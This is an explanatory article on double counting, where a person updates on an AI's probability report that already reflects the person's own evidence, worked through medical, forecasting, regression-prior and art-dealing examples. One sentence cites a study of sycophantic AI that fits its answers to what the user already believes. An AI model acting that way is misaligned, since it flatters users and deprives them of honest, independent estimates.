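# Double counting when an AI's probability report already reflects the verifier's own evidence

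## What goes wrong when an AI's probability already contains your evidence?

Double counting is an error in probabilistic reasoning in which one piece of evidence reaches a person by two routes and the person updates on it twice, as if it were two separate pieces. The error is older than AI. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, describe it as a long-standing failure of information fusion, the field of engineering that merges reports from several sensors into one estimate. Researchers in decentralized estimation call the reuse of the same information "data incest", a term that also appears in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026). Double counting can now also happen when a person who has evidence about a claim asks an AI how probable the claim is, and the AI has already used the same evidence to reach its answer.

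Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has a disease. Of the patients who come to her with this complaint, one in ten has it. She orders a test, which comes back positive, and then asks an AI for the probability of the disease. The AI can read the patient's file, where the laboratory has entered the test result, and it reports 67%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mentions nearly the same case, in which a physician fails to recognize that an AI's recommendation already includes key test results. In a survey experiment reported in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), practising Danish physicians responded to a dipstick result even when the AI signal already included it.

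The doctor is the verifier, meaning the person (or computer system) who holds evidence about a claim and must decide how much an AI's answer should change her belief. The AI's report is the probability it states.

### The doctor's 50% and the AI's 67%

Before the test, the doctor's probability is 10%. This is the prior, the probability of the claim before counting any evidence from the case itself. Clinicians call it the pretest probability. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains that before anyone has questioned or examined the patient, it roughly equals the prevalence of the disease.

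The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 2 to 1 mean 67%.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the doctor's test comes out positive for 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who do not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The doctor's prior probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a positive test raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

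The AI has one more piece of evidence. The old records in the file note an earlier symptom, which 60% of people with the disease have had and 30% of people without it, so the note has a likelihood ratio of 2. The AI starts from the same prior odds of 1/9, multiplies them by 9 and then by 2, and gets odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Assume that it does this correctly, so that none of the problems below are due to a mistake by the AI.

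Counting patients gives the same figures. Of 10,000 patients with the complaint, 1,000 have the disease and 9,000 do not. The test is positive for 900 of the ill and 900 of the healthy, so the doctor's probability is 50%. Among those who test positive, the note is in the files of 540 ill patients and 270 healthy ones, so two thirds of the 810 patients with both a positive test and the note are ill. The doctor has not read the note, but the AI's report fully reflects it and she has no evidence that the AI lacks, so 67% is the right answer for her too.

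Multiplying 9 by 2 was valid only because the test and the note are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has the disease, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The note is present in 60% of ill patients' files and 30% of healthy patients' files, whatever the test result. Two items can be related in general and still count as separate evidence about a claim. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate conditional independence with a woman called Carol and her dog. Carol is more often at home in the evening, and the dog barks mostly when she is out, so the hour and the barking are related. But for someone who already knows whether Carol is at home, the hour doesn't help predict whether the dog is barking.

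In one worked example, Parikh and colleagues assess a patient for glaucoma by multiplying likelihood ratios of 6.25 for raised eye pressure, 20 for an examination of the optic disc and 20 for a scan of the retinal nerve fibre layer. They reach a probability of 98.7%. But the examination had already found a defect in the nerve fibre layer, so the scan may have detected the same damage again. If the scan added no new information, the probability should have stayed at its earlier value of 79%. Parikh and colleagues do not include dependence between tests among the limitations they list.

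Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, and the weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals final log-odds. Both can be measured in decibans by taking the logarithm to base 10 and multiplying by ten. Good estimates that one deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. In decibans, the doctor's prior is −9.5, the positive test weighs +9.5 and the note weighs +3.0. The weights of separate items can be added if the items are conditionally independent.

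### The naive 95%

The doctor, whose own probability is 50%, now updates on the AI's report. She knows that the AI started from the same 10% prior as she did, and she does not want to count that prior twice. So she divides the AI's odds of 2 by the prior odds of 1/9 and gets 18, which appears to be the factor by which the AI's evidence raised the odds. She multiplies her own odds of 1 by 18 and gets 18 to 1, or about 95%.

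This procedure is naive combination, which means updating on the report as if it were conditionally independent of the verifier's evidence. Salinas and Stanford derive the formula, which multiplies the two odds and divides by the prior odds, and show that it is exact for conditionally independent sources. But the doctor has applied it to a report that depends on her own test.

| | Odds | Probability | Log-odds (decibans) |
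|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 9 | 10% | −9.5 |
| Doctor, after the test | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| AI's report, from the test and the note | 2 to 1 | 67% | 3.0 |
| Right answer for the doctor | 2 to 1 | 67% | 3.0 |
| Naive combination | 18 to 1 | 95% | 12.6 |

The doctor multiplied by 18 where she should have multiplied by 2. The surplus factor is 18/2 = 9, which is exactly the likelihood ratio of the positive test, so she counted the test twice. In the last column, the surplus is 9.5 decibans (12.6 less 3.0, allowing for rounding), which is the weight of the test. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, writing that a worker who treats overlapping evidence as independent "counts the shared part twice". The doctor's belief and the report shared both the prior odds and the test, and she removed only the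 prior odds when she divided by them.

The doctor's 95% would be right for a patient with two positive tests, but her patient has had only one. Of the 810 patients with a positive test and the note in their files, 540 are ill and 270 are healthy. If all of them took a second test, as accurate as the first and conditionally independent of it, 486 of the ill patients and 27 of the healthy ones would test positive again, and 486 out of 513 is 95%. If she reasoned this way about all 810 after one test, she would expect about 767 of them to have the disease, when only 540 do.

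The factor of 18 is correct for someone who knows only the prior. The AI reports 67% for 540 of the 1,000 ill patients (54%) and 270 of the 9,000 healthy ones (3%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. A colleague who knew only the prior could multiply the prior odds of 1/9 by 18 and correctly get 67%. The doctor, however, already knows that her patient tested positive. Among patients who tested positive, the AI reports 67% for 60% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so for her the report has a likelihood ratio of only 2. On the scale that Parikh and colleagues offer clinicians, a likelihood ratio above 10 brings a "large and often conclusive" increase in the probability of disease, while 2 lies on the border between a minimal increase and a small one.

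Double counting pushes belief in the direction of the shared evidence, so it can move the doctor the wrong way. Suppose the test had been negative. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, or 1/9, which lowers the doctor's probability from 10% to 1.2%. The AI, which has both the negative test and the note, reports 2.4%. The doctor should move up to 2.4%, because the note is the only evidence behind the report that she lacks, and it favours the disease. Under naive combination, she instead compares 2.4% with the prior of 10%, treats the report as evidence against the disease, and drops to 0.3%.

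### Why the error looks like corroboration

Nothing in the doctor's situation shows her that the 95% is a mistake. She ran a test and formed a view, and an AI then gave a somewhat higher probability for the same conclusion. People usually become more confident when this happens, and they are right to if the AI's evidence is separate from their own.

In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags from conditionally independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. Amin and colleagues contrast this with an AI that mainly summarizes evidence the expert already uses, such as the same X-ray, and so adds almost nothing to what the expert knows. In that case the second flag should leave the probability close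 to 6.5%. The doctor cannot tell from the flags alone which situation she is in. She needs to know where the AI's flag came from or, in the terms of *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, whether it introduces evidence or inherits it.

Shared evidence also produces agreement by itself. A false positive on the test misleads both the doctor and the AI, so their agreement doesn't protect against that error. If the AI had read only the test result, it would have reported 50%, the same as the doctor's own figure, and she would have learned nothing from the report. Naive combination would still have raised her probability to 90%. Treating dependent sources as if they were independent is called correlation neglect, which Amin and colleagues describe as agreement "mistakenly interpreted as independent corroboration".

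Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave an older psychological account of why such agreement is persuasive. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they observed that people are more confident in a prediction when its inputs are consistent. For example, people are more confident predicting a student's final grade average from a first year of straight Bs than from a first year with many As and Cs. But inputs are most often consistent when they are redundant, and redundant inputs support less accurate predictions than independent ones of the same quality, so redundancy tends to raise confidence while lowering accuracy. They were writing about the inputs to a person's own prediction, not about advice from a machine, but the doctor's two inputs have the same defect. Her test result and the AI's report agree partly because the AI used the test result to produce its report.

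### Shared, private and new evidence

In the doctor's case, the positive test is shared evidence, meaning case evidence that the verifier holds and that has also affected the AI's report. The note in the old records is new evidence, which affects the report but which the verifier does not hold. Private evidence is evidence that the verifier holds but that has not affected the report. The doctor has none in this example, but she would if the patient had mentioned a telling detail in the consulting room and nobody had typed it into the file.

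These definitions depend on what affected the AI's report, not just on what the AI had access to. If the file also held a temperature reading that the doctor knew about and the AI ignored, the reading would be private evidence. The labels also depend on who is using the report. The test and the note are both new evidence to the colleague, who knows only the prior, so the colleague may use the full factor of 18.

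Naive combination goes wrong only because it counts the shared evidence twice. Suppose the AI had seen the note but not the test. It would have multiplied the prior odds of 1/9 by 2 and reported 18%, far below the doctor's 50%. Dividing the reported odds by the prior odds gives a factor of 2, which correctly moves the doctor from 50% to 67%. So the report of 18% should raise her probability as much as the report of 67% does, even though it seems to contradict her.

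The doctor has a single AI report that depends on her own evidence. Shao and colleagues study dependence between reports, such as when several AI systems agree because they draw on the same sources. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers an AI that fits its answers to what the user already believes, but the doctor's AI would report 67% whatever she believed.

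## How does the verifier's evidence get into an AI's report?

The doctor's test result reached the AI through the patient's file. Evidence can also reach a report as an input to a predictive model, through a web search, through the AI's training text, or second-hand through a news story, summary or market price that already reflects it. These routes differ in how much the verifier can see. The doctor can find her test in the patient's file, but she cannot inspect the training text.

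### From the patient's file to the market price

Anything in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers, can affect the report. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) put numerical observations and a written description of the problem into the prompt, and the model returned a probability distribution for values not yet observed. That distribution already reflects the observations. An analyst who used it as a starting point and then updated on the same observations would count them twice. This mistake is easy to avoid if the analyst wrote the prompt, and harder if software assembled it from a patient's file or a folder of documents.

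Many predictive models, unlike language models, are formulas that turn a fixed list of measurements into a probability. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, built one to recognize urinary tract infections in people living with dementia. Its ten inputs come from motion sensors around the home and a sleep mat in the bed. Suppose a nurse sees in the sleep-mat record that a patient slept badly, suspects an infection and then asks for the model's probability. The bad night may already have raised that probability. A radiologist has the same problem with an AI that has read the same X-ray. If the nurse's patient has also complained of pain, the complaint is private evidence, because no sensor records it.

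A model with a search tool can find the verifier's evidence by itself. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system in which several copies of a language model each choose what to search for, read the news and estimate a probability. On 64 questions that were still open when the system answered them, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Much of the forecasts' accuracy therefore came from recent news, which a well-informed verifier may have read too.

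Evidence in the training data is harder to see. Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the column names and opening rows of some public medical datasets and let it continue the text. It continued the Heart Disease and Breast Cancer datasets without an error, though it could not complete rows picked at random. Outsiders usually have to infer from a model's output whether its training data included the evidence. Even the six openly available models that Requeima and colleagues used had undisclosed training sets.

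An AI may receive evidence second-hand, with no sign of where it came from. Alur and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would be released before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after 4 July, and the market's probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. An AI that is given this price has in effect received the announcement. A verifier who has read the announcement could search the AI's prompt for it, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the AI's report is independent of it.

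### A prior that may already contain the data

Statisticians have begun to ask language models for priors. These priors are AI reports too, and they may reflect the dataset that the statistician is about to analyse, even though the name suggests that no case evidence has affected them.

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of the method in *LMPriors*. One of their tasks was to decide which of two variables causes the other, for example whether inflation raises wages or wages raise inflation. They gave the language model GPT-3 the variables' names and descriptions and calculated the log of the ratio between the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They then added a score computed from the data by a statistical method. This is the same sum as in the doctor's case, log-odds plus weight of evidence, and it is correct only if the data had not already influenced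 GPT-3's answer. For another task, choosing which variables to keep in a model, they used public datasets on California house prices and breast cancer, the kind of material likely to appear in web text used for training.

In later work, Capstick and colleagues used language models to get priors for the coefficients of a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome such as a house's price from features such as its size and age. Each coefficient is how much the outcome changes with one feature. They asked the models for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 wordings of the request, then merged the answers into one prior and updated it on data.

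Suppose a dataset, taken alone, gives a coefficient of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the probability that the coefficient is positive is 97.7%. A statistician takes the prior from a language model, which also answers 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only because its training text included a published analysis of this dataset. Bayesian updating adds the precisions (1 divided by the squared standard deviation), so 25 plus 25 gives 50, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14. The estimate stays at 0.4, but the probability that the coefficient is positive rises to 99.8%, even though the model's answer added no new evidence.

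Capstick and colleagues think that memorized rows had little effect on their priors. They showed the models only feature names and descriptions, and elicited priors also helped on the infection data, which are private and so cannot have been in the training text. There the priors let them reach good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study. This result shows that such priors can be useful without exposure to the data, but not that the priors for the public datasets were free of exposure, because a model can absorb what the rows imply without memorizing them. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, point out that standard benchmark datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials, with the signs of the coefficients.

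This also makes it harder to judge a prior by how well it agrees with the data. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) examines that agreement for priors suggested by language models. Good agreement could mean that the model contributed sound outside knowledge, or that it had already been exposed to the data. In the second case, the statistician should give the prior less weight rather than more.

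Zou and Liu tried to distinguish recall from understanding. When they replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative prior every time, centred on zero, so the useful content had come from the names. That result is consistent with both explanations. They then collected 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City in May and June 2026, too late for the model they used, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to have seen them. With 20 sales as training data, the elicited prior still cut the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. They also generated three datasets from formulas in physics and economics and left the formulas out of the prompt. The model got the sign of every relevant coefficient right, but not the sizes.

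The New York test rules out memorized rows. As Zou and Liu note, it doesn't rule out recall of relationships that have held for years, such as the link between floor area and price. That recall need not cause double counting. The statistician can properly use the 2026 sales to update a prior that reflects earlier sales, provided that the relationship has not changed. Double counting would occur if the statistician also added the earlier sales to the analysis.

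### A forecast made with sight of the price

In forecasting, the verifier's evidence is often a market price. A prediction market contract that costs 80 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 80%. Suppose a forecaster sees that price, asks a language model for a forecast, and also gets 80%. If the prior was 50% and the two figures rested on separate evidence, multiplying the odds would give 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the model had the price and repeated it, the probability should stay at 80%.

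Models do repeat forecasts that they see in their prompts. ForecastBench (2025), a benchmark that compares the forecasts of people and language models, gave some models "freeze values", which were forecasts made by a human crowd. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark now gives "Baseline" models no market forecasts and "Tournament" models the current one. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions.

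Alur and colleagues measured what the market price contributes. They ran a language model on the benchmark's prediction-market questions, with and without search and with and without the price. They blocked the largest prediction markets' sites so that the model could not look the price up.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Language model, no search, no price | 0.116 |
| Language model, no search, with price | 0.103 |
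| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model, with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Language model, with search and price | 0.075 |

Giving the price to a model without search closed about 42% of the gap between it and the model with search. Alur and colleagues attribute this to the price summarizing a large volume of relevant information. So the price and the news are partly the same evidence, and a forecaster who follows the market shares evidence even with an AI that has only read newspapers. The model that had the price but no search also did worse than the price alone. Its report reflected the forecaster's evidence slightly inaccurately and, on average, added nothing that made up for the inaccuracy.

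Alur and colleagues then looked for the best weights for averaging the price with the system's forecast. On the same market questions, these were 0.87 for the forecast and 0.14 for the price (rounded), and the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075. They conclude that the price adds no signal to their forecasts. But 0.075 is also the score of the version that had received the price, so the forecast probably already reflected it. If so, the low weight means only that the price had little left to add. The price is informative, since supplying it had improved the score from 0.085 to 0.075. The weights are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the price that runs from 0 to 0.58.

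On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy markets, the price did better than the system, scoring 0.111 against the system's 0.126. The best weighted average of the two gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts must have contained some information that the price lacked.

A weighted average limits the damage from double counting because it always lies between the two probabilities being averaged. Using the market probability twice gives it too much weight, but averaging cannot turn 80% and 80% into 94%. This may explain why one method benefits even though it deliberately uses the market probability twice. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on whether a company will mention a given word in its earnings call. The method includes the market probability in the prompt as a baseline for the model to evaluate, then combines the model's answer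 with that same probability. The combination improved the predictions, perhaps because it corrected answers that were too far from the market probability.

A market price can influence an AI's report even when the forecaster leaves it out of the prompt. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that human forecasts can reach a model through its training data or its search results. Their example is a Manifold Markets question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning in public since May 2023. Blocking prediction markets also doesn't keep out information from other markets. Alur and colleagues reproduce a model's forecast about a corporate bond index, whose reasoning includes the claim that markets "already discount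 the possibility of a September rate cut". A verifier who follows bond prices shares that evidence.

### Present evidence, general knowledge and shared mistakes

Evidence in a prompt or a training set can go unused, like the temperature reading that the doctor's AI ignored. GPT-3.5-turbo could recite the opening rows of the Heart Disease dataset, yet many of the priors it gave for that dataset were the uninformative default, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zou and Liu tested evidence in the prompt by keeping the feature names of 28 problems and shuffling the one-line descriptions, so that each name stood next to the wrong description. On 17 of the problems the prior hardly changed, because the names determined the answer. A verifier who subtracted the weight of evidence that the model had ignored would make the opposite mistake to double counting and end up with too little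 confidence.

A verifier and an AI can share general knowledge without sharing evidence about the case. The doctor and the AI both rely on the test's known accuracy, which researchers measured on other patients. That accuracy determines how much weight a positive result deserves, but it isn't evidence that this patient had one. Similarly, a forecaster and an AI may both know how often technology companies keep to their announced release dates, but only the announcement about Grok 4 is case evidence. Whether a fact is general knowledge or evidence depends on the claim. Thousands of past house sales are general knowledge if the claim is about the price of one house, but they are evidence if it is about the coefficient that links floor area to price. In the second case, anyone who already has the sales data can count it twice.

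A verifier and an AI can also be wrong together without sharing any case evidence. Suppose the doctor and the AI both start from a prior of 10% when the true rate of the disease among such patients is 5%. Even if she combines everything correctly, she will reach 67% instead of 49%. Removing her test from the AI's file would not correct this error.

Shared flaws in reasoning have the same effect. Zou and Liu found that the errors of models from Anthropic and Google were almost perfectly correlated, and they traced much of this to one mistake. A regression coefficient describes the effect of a feature while the others stay fixed, but the models reported the effect of each feature by itself. For example, large houses have more bedrooms, so houses with more bedrooms tend to have higher prices, even if an extra bedroom adds little to the price of a house of a given size. A statistician who guessed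 coefficients this way would make the same mistake and agree with the models. As with double counting, that agreement would deserve less trust than it seems to, but the statistician could not correct for it by subtracting the weight of a particular item of evidence.

Correlated errors are a poor measure of shared evidence. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41 between the size of language models' forecasting errors and the size of the market's errors on the same questions. Shared news could produce that pattern, but so could surprising outcomes, which lead to large errors for every forecaster regardless of what each has read.

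### When using data twice is legitimate

Philosophers of science have objected to a blanket rule against using data twice. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that, in Bayesian terms, it is entirely proper to use the same data to calibrate a climate model and to confirm it. Calibration means choosing values for the settings that physics alone does not fix, such as how strongly particles in the air cool the planet, so that the model best matches observed temperatures. They disagree with the many climate scientists who hold that the same temperatures cannot then confirm the model, and that confirmation needs separate data.

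They treat a model with open settings as a family of specific models, one for each combination of values. The probability of the data under the family is the average of their probabilities under its members, weighted by how plausible each member was before the data. Suppose two families, straight lines and curves, are equally plausible at the outset, and each has two equally plausible members. If the data have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 under the two lines and 0.1 under each curve, the average is 0.3 for the lines and 0.1 for the curves. This 3 to 1 ratio raises the probability of the lines from 50% to 75%. The same data also make the first line twice as probable as the second, so a single update both calibrates the family of lines and confirms it against the curves.

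Counting the weight twice would instead mean keeping the 3 to 1 odds and the new preference for the first line, then applying the same data again as if they were new. The average for the lines would be two thirds of 0.4 plus one third of 0.2, or 0.33, against 0.1 for the curves. Multiplying 3 by 3.33 gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91% instead of 75%.

Steele and Werndl find the legitimate procedure in published climate research. Harvey and Kaufmann, for example, used past temperatures to narrow the range for the cooling effect of particles, and the same temperatures also favoured models with both natural and human influences over models with only human influences.

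Steele and Werndl also accept that illegitimately counting evidence twice is a real danger. In their example, a detective finds an earring and some strands of hair at the scene and concludes that a rich lady visiting the manor probably killed the host. That judgment already rests on both clues, so if the detective then became more certain because they fit the theory, the same likelihood ratio would be applied twice. Citing earlier work on climate models, Steele and Werndl add that this can happen unwittingly when evidence has already shaped a prior. A statistician who takes a prior from a language model runs this risk. Their remedy is to go back to the probability the detective would have assigned without the evidence, rather than to find separate data, although they concede that philosophers disagree about how to construct that probability.

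A verifier may use the same evidence for two purposes. The doctor could compare the AI's report with her test result to judge whether the AI reads laboratory values correctly, and also use the result to raise her probability of the disease, as long as she counts the result's likelihood ratio only once in that probability.

Zou and Liu use the same small dataset to decide how far to trust a language model's prior and to update that prior. They try different widths for the prior around the model's best guess, keep the width that makes the data most probable, and then update as usual. In a test with deliberately wrong guesses, this cut the harm they did to about a quarter. But a full Bayesian calculation would average over all the widths, while this method treats the chosen width as if it had been known in advance, so it partly counts the data twice. With 20 data points, intervals that should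 have contained 90% of the true coefficients contained between 33% and 71%. Zou and Liu do not attribute this shortfall to reusing the data, and intervals based on the language model's own widths also fell short, at 60% to 81%.

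## What is the correct way to combine a report with evidence it already uses?

In the original case the doctor could adopt the AI's 67%, because she had no evidence that the AI lacked. Now suppose the patient also tells her about a symptom that nobody enters in the file. The symptom is three times as probable in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so the doctor has private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The AI has evidence the doctor lacks, the note in the old records, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Both have the test result.

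### The subtraction rule

Write p for the prior log-odds, and s, v and n for the weights of the shared, private and new evidence. The weights of conditionally independent items add up, so:

- the verifier's log-odds are p + s + v
- the AI's log-odds are p + s + n
- the log-odds on all the evidence together are p + s + v + n

Adding the verifier's log-odds to the AI's gives 2p + 2s + v + n. That sum contains everything in the right answer, plus an extra p and an extra s. The correct rule is therefore to add the two positions and subtract p + s once:

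(p + s + v) + (p + s + n) − (p + s) = p + s + v + n

The subtracted quantity, p + s, is the log odds of someone who has only the prior and the shared evidence. In terms of odds, the verifier multiplies her odds by the AI's and divides by that person's odds.

The test alone took the doctor from 10% to 50%, so the odds on the shared evidence are 1 to 1. The symptom then raises her own odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, while the AI reports odds of 2 to 1. The rule gives 3 × 2 / 1 = 6 to 1, or 86%. Multiplying the prior odds by all three likelihood ratios gives the same result, 1/9 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 6.

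Naive combination subtracts p but not s, so it overshoots by s. The doctor using it would divide by the prior odds of 1/9 instead of by 1, and get odds of 54 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

A cruder method multiplies the two raw odds without dividing out the prior or the shared evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, note that this counts any prior other than 50% twice, and that with shared evidence the error is p + s, the prior plus the shared evidence in decibans. In the doctor's case it gives the right answer, 3 × 2 = 6, only because the prior of −9.5 decibans and the test of +9.5 happen to cancel. If the test had been negative, the doctor's probability would be 3.6% and the AI's 2.4%. Multiplying their raw odds would give less than 0.1%, while all the evidence together would support 6.9%.

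Subtracting p + s from the doctor's own position leaves v, so the rule reduces to adding her private evidence to the AI's report. The doctor can start from the AI's odds of 2 to 1 and multiply by 3 for the symptom. She doesn't need to know what the AI found in the old records or how strong the test's evidence is, but she does need to know that the test affected the report and the symptom did not.

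Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, derives the same rule for groups of people, such as a jury whose members have all read the charge but have each noticed different things in court. For two people, the rule multiplies their probabilities for each hypothesis, divides by the probability that the shared information alone would justify, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Both people's probabilities already reflect the shared information, so multiplying them counts it twice, and the division removes the extra count.

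### No overlap and complete overlap

The table varies what the AI has used. The doctor has the test and the symptom throughout, so her own probability is always 75%.

| Evidence the AI has used | AI's report | Right answer | Naive combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 18% | 86% | 86% |
| Test and note | 67% | 86% | 98% |
| Test, symptom and note | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| Test | 50% | 75% | 96% |

The first three reports should all bring the doctor to 86%, because in each case the note is the only thing she lacks.

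When there is no overlap, s is zero and naive combination is exact. The combined probability can then be higher than both of the original probabilities, as 86% is higher than 75% and 18%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this effect synergy and defend it against the suspicion that a combined probability should stay within the range of the opinions being combined.

When the AI has used all of the doctor's evidence, v is zero and the rule returns the AI's report. When the doctor has all of the AI's evidence, n is zero and the rule returns her own probability, whatever the AI reports. In the last row, the AI's 50% is no reason for her to lower her 75%, because she knows it is lower due to the AI not having been told about the symptom. Averaging the two figures would give 62.5%, which gives too little weight to what the patient told her.

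If v and n are both zero, the two positions are identical and neither should change. Dietrich opens with a group in which everyone assigns a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all have the same information, the group should keep the 70%, but if their information differs, the right figure may be much higher or, less obviously, much lower.

### Two reports of 73% that support 27%

Suppose a dealer wants to know whether a painting is genuine, and half of all paintings of its kind are genuine. The painting comes with a certificate, which 80% of genuine paintings and 4% of forgeries have, so the certificate has a likelihood ratio of 20. The dealer has analysed the paint and found an oddity that occurs in 10% of genuine paintings and 74% of forgeries. An AI has read the certificate but has no information about the paint. It has found a gap in the ownership records, which also occurs in 10%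 of genuine paintings and 74% of forgeries. In natural logarithms, p is 0, s is about +3, and v and n are each about −2.

The dealer's log-odds are 3 − 2 = +1, or 73%, and so are the AI's. Simply adding the two gives +2, or 88%, but this counts the shared +3 twice. Counting it once gives the correct total, 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, or 27%.

Counting paintings gives the same answer. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine paintings and 10,000 forgeries. The certificate and the odd paint occur together in 800 of the genuine paintings and 296 of the forgeries, so the dealer's 73% is correct given his evidence. Of these, 80 genuine paintings and 219 forgeries also have the gap in the records, so the probability that a painting with all three is genuine is 80 out of 299, or 27%.

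The dealer and the AI each had a different piece of bad news, and each judged that the certificate outweighed it. Combining their evidence correctly means counting the certificate once and including both pieces of bad news, which together outweigh it. With an even prior and favourable shared evidence, this reversal happens whenever v and n are each too weak to cancel s but together are strong enough.

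The dealer makes the same mistake as the doctor with the negative test. He compares the report with the prior instead of with the 95% that the certificate alone would justify. An AI that has read the certificate and still says only 73% must have found evidence against the painting's authenticity. The dealer should therefore treat the report as evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio of 1/7.4 for authenticity.

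Dietrich tabulates how strongly the combined probability depends on what the shared information alone would justify. If two people each report 75%, and the shared information alone would justify 10%, the combined probability is 98.8%. It falls to 90% if the shared information justifies 50%, to 75% if it justifies 75%, and to 50% if it justifies 90%. Stronger shared support lowers the result because the two reports are held fixed, so the more the shared information supports the claim, the less support the separate information must have given.

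The dealer's error is worse than overconfidence. The doctor who reached 98% instead of 86% was too sure of something that was probably true, and she could have reduced the error by moving her figure some way towards 50%. The dealer believes something that is probably false, and shrinking 88% towards 50% will never take it below 50%. Averaging the two 73% reports doesn't correct the error either, since the result is still 73%. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, rejects the principle that a listener should always adopt the probability two experts agree on, because independent evidence can justify a more extreme figure. The painting is also a counterexample to this principle, because the correct probability is below 50% even though both reports are 73%.

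### What the rule assumes

The calculation so far assumes that the doctor and the AI start from the same prior and give the shared evidence the same weight, and that the three parts are conditionally independent.

Suppose the AI learned from a hospital where 30% of patients with this complaint have the disease. It starts from odds of 3 to 7, applies the test and the note correctly, and reports 89%. The doctor, who still thinks the prior is 10%, applies the rule and gets 96%. All the evidence together would justify 96% under a prior of 30%, so she has adopted the AI's prior without noticing. This may be an improvement if the other hospital's patients resemble hers. If they don't, she has to divide by the AI's odds on the shared evidence (27 to 7) instead of her own (1 to 1), which brings her back to 86%. She can't do this without knowing the AI's prior, because a report of 89% could equally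 come from a prior of 10% and new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.7.

A disagreement about the weight of the test has the same effect. If the AI gives the positive result a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 9, it reports 82%, and the rule raises the doctor's probability from 75% to 93%. She has removed a factor of 9 from a report that contained a factor of 20, so the rule counts the remaining factor of 2.2 as new evidence. If the AI gives the result a likelihood ratio of only 4, it reports 47%, and the rule lowers her probability from 75% to 73%, even though the note favours the disease.

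Dietrich treats disagreement about the prior and disagreement about the shared evidence as one, since the two together determine a single figure, the probability given the shared information. The general version of the formula divides each person's probability by that person's own figure. The group must still agree on one figure to start from, and Dietrich suggests a compromise with equal weights, because at that stage everyone has the same information and differs only in how to interpret it. Dietrich has the group accept each person's reading of their private evidence, partly because nobody else may have seen it. A verifier who uses the rule also accepts the AI's reading of the new evidence, so if the AI exaggerates how strong the note is as evidence, her answer will include that exaggeration.

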